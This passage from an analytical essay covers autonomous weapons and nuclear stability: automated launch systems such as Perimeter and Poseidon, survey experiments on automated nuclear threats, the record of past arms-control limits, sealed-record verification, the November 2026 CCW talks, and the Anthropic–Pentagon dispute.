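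Gradual losses are also dangerous. If each conventional raid destroys 10 per cent of a state's remaining launchers, the state has 59 per cent left after five raids (0.9⁵). Its government may then feel that it must use its nuclear weapons or lose them, even if it doesn't expect a nuclear attack. In the earlier example, if the government expected a loss of 40 from conventional raids while it waited, the strike threshold would fall from 0.6 to about 0.33.

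Governments worried about conventional attacks on nuclear forces well before modern drones existed. Altmann and Sauer trace the concern to the precision bombs of the 1990s and 2000s. In the New START treaty of 2010, the United States and Russia acknowledged that conventional warheads on long-range missiles could affect strategic stability. Altmann and Sauer expect autonomous weapons to make the problem worse, partly by creating new ways to threaten missile submarines. They also worry that small drones could kill the leaders who control nuclear weapons. Such a "decapitation" attack would need much less explosive than an attack on the weapons themselves.

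Some protection is cheap. Concrete shelters and nets would stop many small drones from reaching parked bombers, and guards could search lorries near the bases. These measures are stabilising because they reduce what an attacker could gain and do not threaten anyone else's forces. Shelters and nets are less useful for radar antennas, which need a clear view of the sky.

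## Automating nuclear launch

Missiles that survive an attack are useless if everyone who could order their launch is dead or cut off. A government that fears a decapitation attack may therefore want to ensure that its forces would retaliate even without its leaders, and one way to do this is to let a machine give the order.

An automatic launch system could make retaliation more likely without adding any missiles. Suppose an attacker expects many of its rival's missiles to survive, but thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of blocking every launch order, which leaves a 30 per cent chance of retaliation. If an automatic system cuts the attacker's chance of blocking every order to 10 per cent, the chance of retaliation rises to 90 per cent. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in deterrence, made a case of this kind in 2019. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) quotes their suggestion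 that the United States may need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence", because newer weapons such as hypersonic missiles leave so little time to respond.

Very few scholars want a machine to launch nuclear weapons, and governments have other ways to make retaliation more certain. According to Blair (*Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, 1993), from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s American commanders had authority to retaliate if they lost contact with the country's leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. British prime ministers leave sealed letters telling submarine captains what to do if the government no longer exists. A state can also build stronger bunkers and communications. In November 2020, according to The Moscow Times (2020), President Putin urged officials to keep upgrading Russia's nuclear command systems, even if they were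 already modern.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

In the 1970s Soviet engineers devised a system that was at least partly automatic. Its name was Perimeter, though Western media usually call it "Dead Hand". Blair, a former American missile launch officer, learned how it worked from Russians who had designed and operated it, and American officials confirmed key details. He described four steps:

1. In a crisis, the General Staff, the highest military body, sends a radio station near Moscow a message containing part of the codes that unlock the missiles. This switches the system on.
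2. Equipment at the station looks for two signs of an attack: a break in communication with the General Staff and nuclear explosions nearby.
3. If it finds both, it composes a launch order and transmits it through a buried antenna to special rockets up to 600 miles away.
4. The rockets launch themselves and fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting the order to nuclear missiles that can fire without any action by their crews.

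On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart. Blair identified this as a rehearsal in which the first missile relayed the launch order to the second. The test is good evidence that the relay worked, but not of who would have made the final decision in a war.

Accounts differ on how much of Perimeter was automatic. Blair wrote that a small team at the station carried out mechanical procedures and that everything else was automatic. But ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* quotes David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the Soviet side of the arms race, as saying "It wasn't fully automatic". In his account, officers in a bunker had to apply criteria before releasing the command rockets. Some people believe those officers would have followed their drill without hesitation, while others believe they would have stopped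 to think. Horowitz adds that people disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed the system. If the officers could refuse, Perimeter automated the transfer of authority to them but left the decision to launch to people.

Hoffman also thought the aim of Perimeter was to relieve the pressure on ageing Soviet leaders, not to deter an American attack. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow his death can wait to find out whether a warning is false. The secrecy around the system fits this explanation, because it can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it. Automation can therefore make leaders less likely to launch in haste, but it adds the risk that the system will launch by mistake.

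Perimeter may still be in use. In 2011 General Sergei Karakayev, who commanded Russia's missile forces, confirmed that it was on combat duty, according to Ryabikhin's *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (2019). It is a backup to the normal command system, in which the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a briefcase for sending codes. A launch needs codes from at least two of them. Ryabikhin also mentions an unconfirmed claim that Perimeter runs on AI software. Russian officials have revealed almost nothing about how the current system works.

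### Poseidon

Russia's Poseidon automates the delivery of a nuclear weapon, but not necessarily the decision to use it. Putin presented it in 2018 as an uncrewed underwater vehicle with a massive nuclear warhead, and Horowitz says that in theory Russia could leave it near the American coast for years. It would have no crew to notice that something had gone wrong, and it might be hard to recall by radio once underwater.

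Horowitz notes controversy over whether Poseidon exists and how close it is to deployment. Putin claimed a successful test in October 2025, but *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, August 2026) still listed nuclear-armed underwater drones among the weapons Russia was developing. Russia's announcements are an unreliable guide to when a weapon will be ready. Putin promoted the Sarmat missile in the same 2018 speech, and Russia originally planned to introduce it that year. The missile's test flight on 12 May 2026 was its first known success since April 2022, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*.

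The United States considered an uncrewed version of its new B-21 bomber but decided against it for nuclear missions. Horowitz expects most countries to avoid uncrewed nuclear weapons if they think they would lose control of them. But he also thinks such weapons could be stabilising, because a country with few submarines might be more confident of its ability to retaliate if it had uncrewed vessels that could stay at sea for months or years.

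### The risk of launch by mistake

As with satellite and radar warnings, requiring two signs of attack helps most if they are unlikely to be wrong together. Suppose that on each day of a crisis, the sensors have a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly detecting nuclear explosions and the station has a 1 in 100 chance of losing contact with the leadership. If these failures are unrelated, the chance of both on the same day is one in a million. But a heavy conventional attack on the capital might set off the sensors and cut communications. If half of false detections came from events that caused both failures, the chance of both would be about 1 in 20,000 a day, or 50 times higher.

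Automatic retaliation lowers the risk of nuclear war only if it prevents more attacks than it causes. A government that puts the chance of a decapitation attack at 1 in 200 a year, and thinks automation would halve it, should accept the system only if it would launch by mistake less than once in 400 years. To be 95 per cent confident of that, the government would need about 1,200 years of operation without a mistaken launch. A more secure government that puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 a year would need about 60,000 years. No state can collect such a record, so leaders would have to trust simulations and their engineers' judgment.

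Modern AI could make an automated launch system harder to check. Perimeter followed fixed rules that engineers could read, whereas a program trained on simulated attacks may fail in ways its designers can't explain. Hackers might also try to trigger or disable the system. *Out of the Loop Again* describes wargames by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues in which many players attacked a weakness in their opponent's nuclear command network when they had the chance. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups that could exploit such a weakness went on to launch a nuclear attack. A state that automates its launch system because it fears for its command network may therefore give its rival another reason to attack that network.

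### Experiments on automated threats

A government could also automate nuclear launch to support aggression. A threat to start a nuclear war against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite the threatening country's own destruction. The usual comparison is with the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel may win, because only the other driver can now avoid a crash. Handing nuclear launch to a computer, which follows its program whatever the consequences, might have the same effect, but if both governments did so, neither could back down.

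*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member. In the scenario, Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, humans kept control of the launch. In the other, Russia's AI would launch automatically if its warning systems detected the NATO attack. Both versions said that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

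In the first two experiments, each member of the public read a randomly chosen version. The first experiment told participants explicitly whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The second left this out, which weakened the contrast between the versions. In the third, Members of Parliament (MPs) read both versions in random order, because there were too few of them to divide into groups. The table shows how answers about the automated threat differed from answers about the ordinary one.

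| | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO intervened | 12 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (about 39% for both) |
| Support for intervening | Lower | Lower, but not statistically significant | 9 points lower |
| Expected chance of an accidental launch if NATO held back | 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

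In the first group, strong opposition to intervening rose from 10.9 per cent with the ordinary threat to 20 per cent with the automated one. Automation made the threat more effective but not reliably successful, since more than 40 per cent still supported intervening in either case.

The MPs' answers are harder to explain, because the MPs were less willing to intervene even though they didn't think the automated threat was more likely to lead to nuclear use. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less certain of their estimates, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters when a machine was in control. A difference of nine points amounts to only about ten or eleven MPs.

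It is doubtful that fear of accidents explains why automated threats work. In the first experiment, automation raised the expected chance of a Russian launch by about 12 percentage points if NATO intervened and about 13 if it held back. By these estimates, holding back would reduce the risk no more than it would under an ordinary threat. People may instead have been reacting to a general sense of danger, or to the fact that nobody can bargain with a computer.

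The experiments probably overstate what a real government could gain, because they removed any doubt about whether Russia had switched the system on. A rival would often suspect a bluff. If people gave the claim only a 50 per cent chance of being true, and treated a bluff like an ordinary threat, the 12-point effect on credibility would fall to about six. Participants also faced no real danger, and all of them were British.

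The public's estimates of accidents are only opinions about a system they had just read about, and the MPs' answers do not show that automated launch would be as safe as human control. But the results suggest that a reckless government might see an advantage in automation even if it knew the system could fail.

### Which states might take the risk

Horowitz expects states to take fewer risks with AI in their nuclear forces when they are confident in their second-strike capability. Such a state could retaliate without automation, so it would gain little from automating, and a mistaken launch would still be disastrous. He thinks Russia, North Korea and perhaps Pakistan may be more tempted to take such risks. Russia considers its conventional forces weaker than America's and may rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war, while North Korea and Pakistan may see their nuclear forces as vulnerable.

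Horowitz adds that autocrats may like automation because it leaves fewer officers who could disobey or turn against them. Autocrats may also be reluctant to give control to a machine, but he thinks their distrust of soldiers could outweigh this. He presents the whole argument as an untested prediction.

Russia is the best supporting case, given Perimeter and Russian interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons. However, the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads when it built Perimeter. It feared that no one would be able to order their use, so confidence in a second strike has to include confidence in the chain of command. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces calls for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system for those forces. This may only mean that officers have standing orders, and no public evidence shows that software would carry out the launch.

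China has publicly agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons, even though it apparently fears an American first strike. Britain has a small force but leaves the decision to launch to people, perhaps because it trusts its submarines to survive an attack. There is little public evidence about automated launch in Pakistan, India or Israel.

American behaviour is consistent with the prediction so far. In 2024 Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued in War on the Rocks that using AI in nuclear forces brought both opportunities and risks, and that the United States could make the world safer by stating its policies more clearly and seeking broad international agreement, since AI was still at an early stage. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) judged that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence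 analysis, operations and office work. Some nuclear work continued, such as using AI to protect command networks from hackers. But the Pentagon may have given nuclear AI low priority because other uses seemed more urgent, rather than because it was confident that it could retaliate.

The record is compatible with Horowitz's prediction but can't confirm it. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, most keep their command systems secret, and the two with the clearest signs of interest in automation are also autocracies, so it is hard to tell whether fear of attack or distrust of subordinates matters more.

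### What the pledges cover

The United States promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. France, Britain and the United States jointly committed to human control the same year. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia has made no such pledge. Scharre and Depp call the Biden-Xi agreement a valuable first step, but say much work remains.

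These commitments rule out a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but leave room for AI in warning and planning. The word "informing" extends the American promise to the information a president receives, but the promise lets AI help prepare that information as long as a person takes part. A president who has four minutes to approve an order based on software's assessment makes the final decision, but has little chance to question that assessment.

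Governments have reasons to leave room for automation, since AI might recognise false alarms and human operators make mistakes too. Ryabikhin writes that the designers of Russia's early-warning system planned a separate visual channel so that an operator could help assess an apparent attack, but later removed it. They argued that highly qualified experts had written the algorithm, while an operator had less training and might be influenced by emotion.

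Automation can also begin after a human has decided to launch. A newer Russian command system is designed to send orders directly to missile launchers, and the American system has long distributed a launch order automatically once a person has activated it. Humans can still control the final decision with both systems, and perhaps with Poseidon too, if a person orders the attack and the vehicle then navigates to the target on its own.

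## Whether restraint and agreements can hold

A government that never planned to automate nuclear launch gives up little by promising to keep people in charge of it. Limits on autonomous weapons, however, would require armed forces to give up something they want, and the last premise of the inevitability argument is that no agreement can get them to do so. States have signed limits on weapons for more than a century. Some of these limits have lasted, while others collapsed as soon as a war began.

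### Five earlier limits

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons that its members consider excessively injurious or indiscriminate. It has five protocols, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026), and one bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. When states adopted that protocol in 1995, a Chinese company was already advertising such a laser and the United States was developing several. The protocol doesn't provide for inspections, yet there is no public sign that any army has fielded blinding lasers on a large scale. Armies gave up little because they could still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs.

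The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons but not their possession. Germany and Britain both held large stocks in the Second World War and did not use them against each other, partly because each feared retaliation. Iraq used chemical weapons in the 1980s against Iran, which had little ability to retaliate with its own. A 1993 convention also banned possession and set up inspections of military sites and chemical factories. Eight states declared stockpiles, and by July 2023 inspectors had confirmed that all the declared weapons had been destroyed. But Syria, which joined in 2013, hid part of its programme and carried out further chemical attacks.

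More than 160 states joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, though the United States, Russia and China did not. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the treaty after Russia invaded Ukraine, because they decided that they might need mines against a Russian attack.

Rules that the main naval powers accepted in the 1930s required a submarine to bring a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. To obey, a submarine had to surface, where even a merchant ship with one gun could sink it. It also had no room for the merchant ship's crew. Germany abandoned the rules step by step in the first months of the Second World War. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

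In a 1972 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against long-range missiles to two sites each, later reduced to one. Such defences needed enormous radars, and American satellites spotted one that the Soviet Union was building where the treaty did not allow it. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build defences against smaller powers such as North Korea.

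| Limit | Military value of what states gave up | Ease of verification | States with the weapon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Low | Hard, with no inspections | Few | Held |
| Chemical weapons | Low against well-protected troops, higher against others | Fair, with intrusive inspections | Eight declared stockpiles | Held in part |
| Landmines | Moderate, but high for countries that fear invasion | Hard for hidden stocks, easier for mines in use | Most armies | Held in part |
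| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | Very high | Easy | All major navies | Failed |
| Missile defence | Possibly high, but unproven | Easy by satellite | Two | Held for 30 years |

Military value explains these results better than ease of verification does. Anyone could see that a submarine had torpedoed a ship without warning, but the rules still failed, while the laser ban has survived without inspectors. A simple model shows why. Suppose a state gains G by breaking an agreement and loses S if others catch it, which happens with probability d. It has reason to comply if

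d × S > G, which is the same as d > G / S.

If S is 100 and G is only 5, as it might be for blinding lasers, a 5 per cent chance of detection is enough. If G is 80, the chance must be above 80 per cent. If G is greater than S, even perfect monitoring makes no difference. The navies in the Second World War were roughly in this position, because their enemies were already doing them as much harm as they could.

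Five cases can't establish a general rule, and the model leaves out public revulsion, which helped the campaigns against gas and mines. It also treats the penalty, S, as fixed, although it depends on whether other states are willing to impose it.

### Where autonomous weapons fall

A ban on all autonomous weapons would be closest to the submarine rules. A submarine that surfaced lost its main advantage, concealment. An autonomous weapon that has to wait for a person's approval loses its speed, and it can't attack at all if jamming has cut its radio link. The prospects for a ban are also poor on the other two measures, because many states could build such weapons and outsiders would struggle to tell whether anyone was cheating.

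Narrower limits are more likely to succeed. Few armies would lose much from a ban on weapons that use facial recognition to target individuals, although some governments might want to use them against their own people. States whose nuclear forces could survive a first strike have little to gain from automating launch. But no navy is likely to give up guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, so a workable treaty would have to exempt them. Only a few states could build large numbers of drones that follow missile submarines, which would simplify negotiations, but those states might value the drones highly.

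### Verifying a difference in software

Inspectors can count missiles or measure a radar, but a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one may differ only in a software setting. The owner could change the setting back after the inspectors left, and few states would let a rival examine the software anyway.

Altmann and Sauer's answer is to check for human control after an attack, using sealed records. Such a system could work like this:

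1. During each attack, equipment at the control station records what the operator saw, what the operator ordered and when.
2. Software computes a hash of the record, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
3. The state sends the hash to a treaty organisation and keeps the record itself secret.
4. If another state later claims that a particular attack was autonomous, the organisation asks for the record, computes its hash and compares the two.

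The organisation would see only the records it asked for, so a state would expose much less than by opening its software to inspectors. Random checks could also catch repeated cheating. Suppose a state carries out 10,000 attacks, 100 of them without human approval. If the organisation checks 200 records at random, it has about an 87 per cent chance of catching at least one of the 100 (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). If the state can forge convincing records for half of the 100, the chance falls to about 63 per cent.

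A state could forge a record before sealing it, because a matching hash proves only that nobody has changed the record since. It could fake the operator's part, or have an officer press a button for every target the software proposes. Even genuine approval may involve little scrutiny, as the reports about Lavender suggest. A state could also attack without submitting a hash. The victim would then have to prove from wreckage who had attacked, which is difficult with cheap drones built from commercial parts.

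A more basic weakness is that sealed records cover only past conduct. They might show in March that a state had kept humans in control in February, but not how it will set its software in a crisis in April. They could therefore deter routine violations in a long war better than violations in the opening minutes of a flash war. Records of real attacks may also expose sensors and tactics, and the states with the most to hide would be the least willing to hand them over.

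### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons within the CCW since 2013, when its members asked their chairperson to organise informal meetings of experts. These took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016 (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*), and a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) followed. The group's instructions have slowly become more ambitious. In 2021, states told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). By 2023, its task was to formulate elements of an "instrument", a deliberately vague word for anything from a treaty to a statement of principles (United Nations, 2025).

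*Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), describes such a system as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. This definition resembles the Pentagon's, and agreement on it was provisional. Human control was more controversial, and WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that some delegations still opposed the concept after more than a decade of talks. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. But RBC-Ukraine reports that American and Russian delegates, who spent about 15 hours editing the text, had removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike.

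The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control (Associated Press, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). RBC-Ukraine says these countries wanted a treaty within a year, but Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes the main proposal as a binding protocol by 2028 and says only about a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. Campaigners also wanted a one-year deadline (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026).

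In August the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, 66 of them members of the CCW. At the conference, around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

Other positions are less clear. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays a report by the Guardian, lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement. It also says that European and NATO states, as well as China and Iran, supported a new protocol or were open to one. The two groups overlap, perhaps because some governments were willing to accept a binding text but did not want to press for it. China's openness may commit it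 to little, because in a 2022 paper it proposed to prohibit only weapons with an extreme set of features that few armies would want, including that nobody could stop them once they had started.

Løvold describes how the text became weaker during the last night. At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had disappeared. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and blames the United States as well as Russia. Diplomats quoted by the Guardian said that Russia had obstructed the talks in bad faith, but that the American delegation had looked for a consensus.

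The conference ended early on 21 November with a two-year mandate to draw up an instrument by 2028. According to A News, the expert group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the way to a binding instrument was "still open". The new mandate goes further than those of 2021 and 2023 because it is for a complete instrument and not just measures or elements, but it doesn't oblige anyone to accept binding rules.

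Each of the CCW's 128 members can block a decision. If each independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, the chance of all 128 accepting it would be only about 28 per cent (0.99¹²⁸). In practice, a small state will rarely want to be the only one to object, but Russia was willing to obstruct. Antena 3 notes that the CCW has produced no new weapons law in 30 years.

### A treaty without the major powers

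Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as states did to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and they have enough support to do so. In October 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a resolution in which, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross, 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument. No single state can veto a General Assembly resolution, but such resolutions do not bind governments, and states that vote for talks may still decline to sign the resulting agreement.

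A treaty made this way could be stricter than anything Russia would accept. It could also influence states that stayed outside, as the mine ban led the United States to restrict its own use of mines for long periods. But the most dangerous encounters between autonomous weapons would involve the United States, China and Russia. If they do not join, the treaty will not change how their drones behave in a narrow sea. Five of Russia's neighbours left the mine ban when they felt threatened, and similar fears could lead states to leave a ban on autonomous weapons.

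The premise that no agreement can work is therefore too broad. A general ban that includes the major military powers does look out of reach for now, but the premise applies less well to limits that require those powers to give up little, or to limits where rivals can see whether each side is complying.

### The 2023 Political Declaration

In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary commitments. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. Governments that endorse it commit to testing military AI throughout its service life, giving it clearly defined uses, and training personnel to understand its limits and resist automation bias. They also commit to being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

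These commitments are plausible remedies for accidents and misplaced trust, since the Patriot crews of 2003 had learned to trust their software too much, and West Point cadets paid more attention than civilians to how well an adviser had been tested. Governments also give up little by agreeing, because armed forces have their own reasons to want reliable weapons. The declaration does much less about arms races. It doesn't limit the number of weapons, and it gives rivals no way to check how well a state has tested them, so a country that skipped its tests could endorse the text without changing anything.

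### Rules for encounters, and a channel for afterwards

In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules for encounters at sea after a series of collisions and near-misses. Their ships had to keep clear of each other, signal their intentions and avoid simulated attacks, and officers from both sides met every year to discuss violations. In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre suggested a similar agreement for autonomous systems as a confidence-building measure, an arrangement that lowers the risk of unintended war without reducing either side's forces.

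States could check compliance with such an agreement without inspecting software. A captain can't tell whether a drone is autonomous, but can use radar to tell whether it has come within two kilometres. Minimum distances would also reduce the chances for a mistake. If rules cut the encounters in the earlier example from 1,000 to 100 a day, the chance of a false engagement within 30 days would fall from 26 to about 3 per cent. States could add a signal that marks a vehicle as operating without a pilot, though a rival couldn't verify it.

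Rules of this kind work only while both sides want to avoid a clash. In March 2023 a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, even though the two countries had agreements on dangerous military behaviour. Chinese officials have long suspected that safety rules would help the United States patrol close to China's coast.

A communication channel lets two governments talk after a clash in which each has lost drones and, based on its own records, blames the other. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a wider dialogue on AI, Axios reported. During the Geneva conference, American officials said that the two presidents had again discussed human control of autonomous weapons, according to Antena 3. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, written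 by an American and a Chinese author, discusses further steps the two countries could take.

The channel is too new to have a track record. A telephone call cannot interrupt an exchange of fire that lasts ten seconds, but it might prevent a second exchange an hour later. This depends on the other side answering. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The caller must also be believed, which is difficult because a government that had ordered an attack would also claim that its drones had malfunctioned. Sealed records could help. Both sides could exchange hashes of their logs within minutes, so that neither could alter them later without detection, and decide afterwards whether to open the logs.

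### Limits on tracking nuclear forces

Better tracking could reduce the losses a state expects if it strikes first and increase the losses its rival expects if attacked. To prevent this, two states could agree to keep underwater drones and attack submarines out of certain waters near each other's missile-submarine bases, or not to interfere with each other's warning satellites. They could partly verify physical limits like these, since a state can search its own coastal waters. A promise not to use software to look for missile launchers in satellite images would be much less useful, because nobody outside the agency running the software could tell whether the promise was being kept.

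Preventing satellites from seeing mobile launchers would also weaken arms control, which depends on counting them. The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union kept mobile launchers in small areas around their bases most of the time, where satellites could count them, but let them disperse over much larger areas under agreed conditions, including in a crisis. Each side could therefore verify numbers without being able to track every launcher in a war. AI makes this arrangement harder to preserve, because a state could use images collected for counting to learn how a rival's launchers look and move.

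A navy that stayed away from Chinese missile submarines would give up a considerable military advantage, because it would also have to stay away from the conventional submarines and ships that shared their harbours. Governments also have no existing agreement to which they could easily add such limits, since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Even the stronger side has a reason to accept some limits, because a rival that is confident its weapons would survive an attack is less likely to launch them on a false alarm. But a government that hopes to destroy its rival's weapons in a war will see those limits as a loss.

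### Companies that refuse

Suppliers can also limit military AI without waiting for governments. The clearest test so far is the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In a statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered to work with the Pentagon on making fully autonomous weapons more reliable, and accepted that they might one day be important for national defence. The company's published position was therefore to delay these weapons and to ban only mass surveillance of Americans.

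The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could expose military systems to an enemy. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. Within days, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. It published a clause that forbids using its system to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The clause adds little protection if Pentagon policy changes.

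One company's refusal can cause delay and expense, especially if armed forces already depend on its product, but it can't stop a determined buyer who has alternatives. If five companies could supply a suitable model and each had an independent 80 per cent chance of refusing, all five would refuse only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The penalties imposed on Anthropic probably make the others less likely to refuse. A shared standard, or a law binding every supplier, would remove the advantage of agreeing when others refuse, but only within the countries that adopted it.

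Refusals by the makers of large language models also have little effect on the weapons themselves. The cheap guidance modules on Ukrainian drones run small image-recognition programs that many companies can write.
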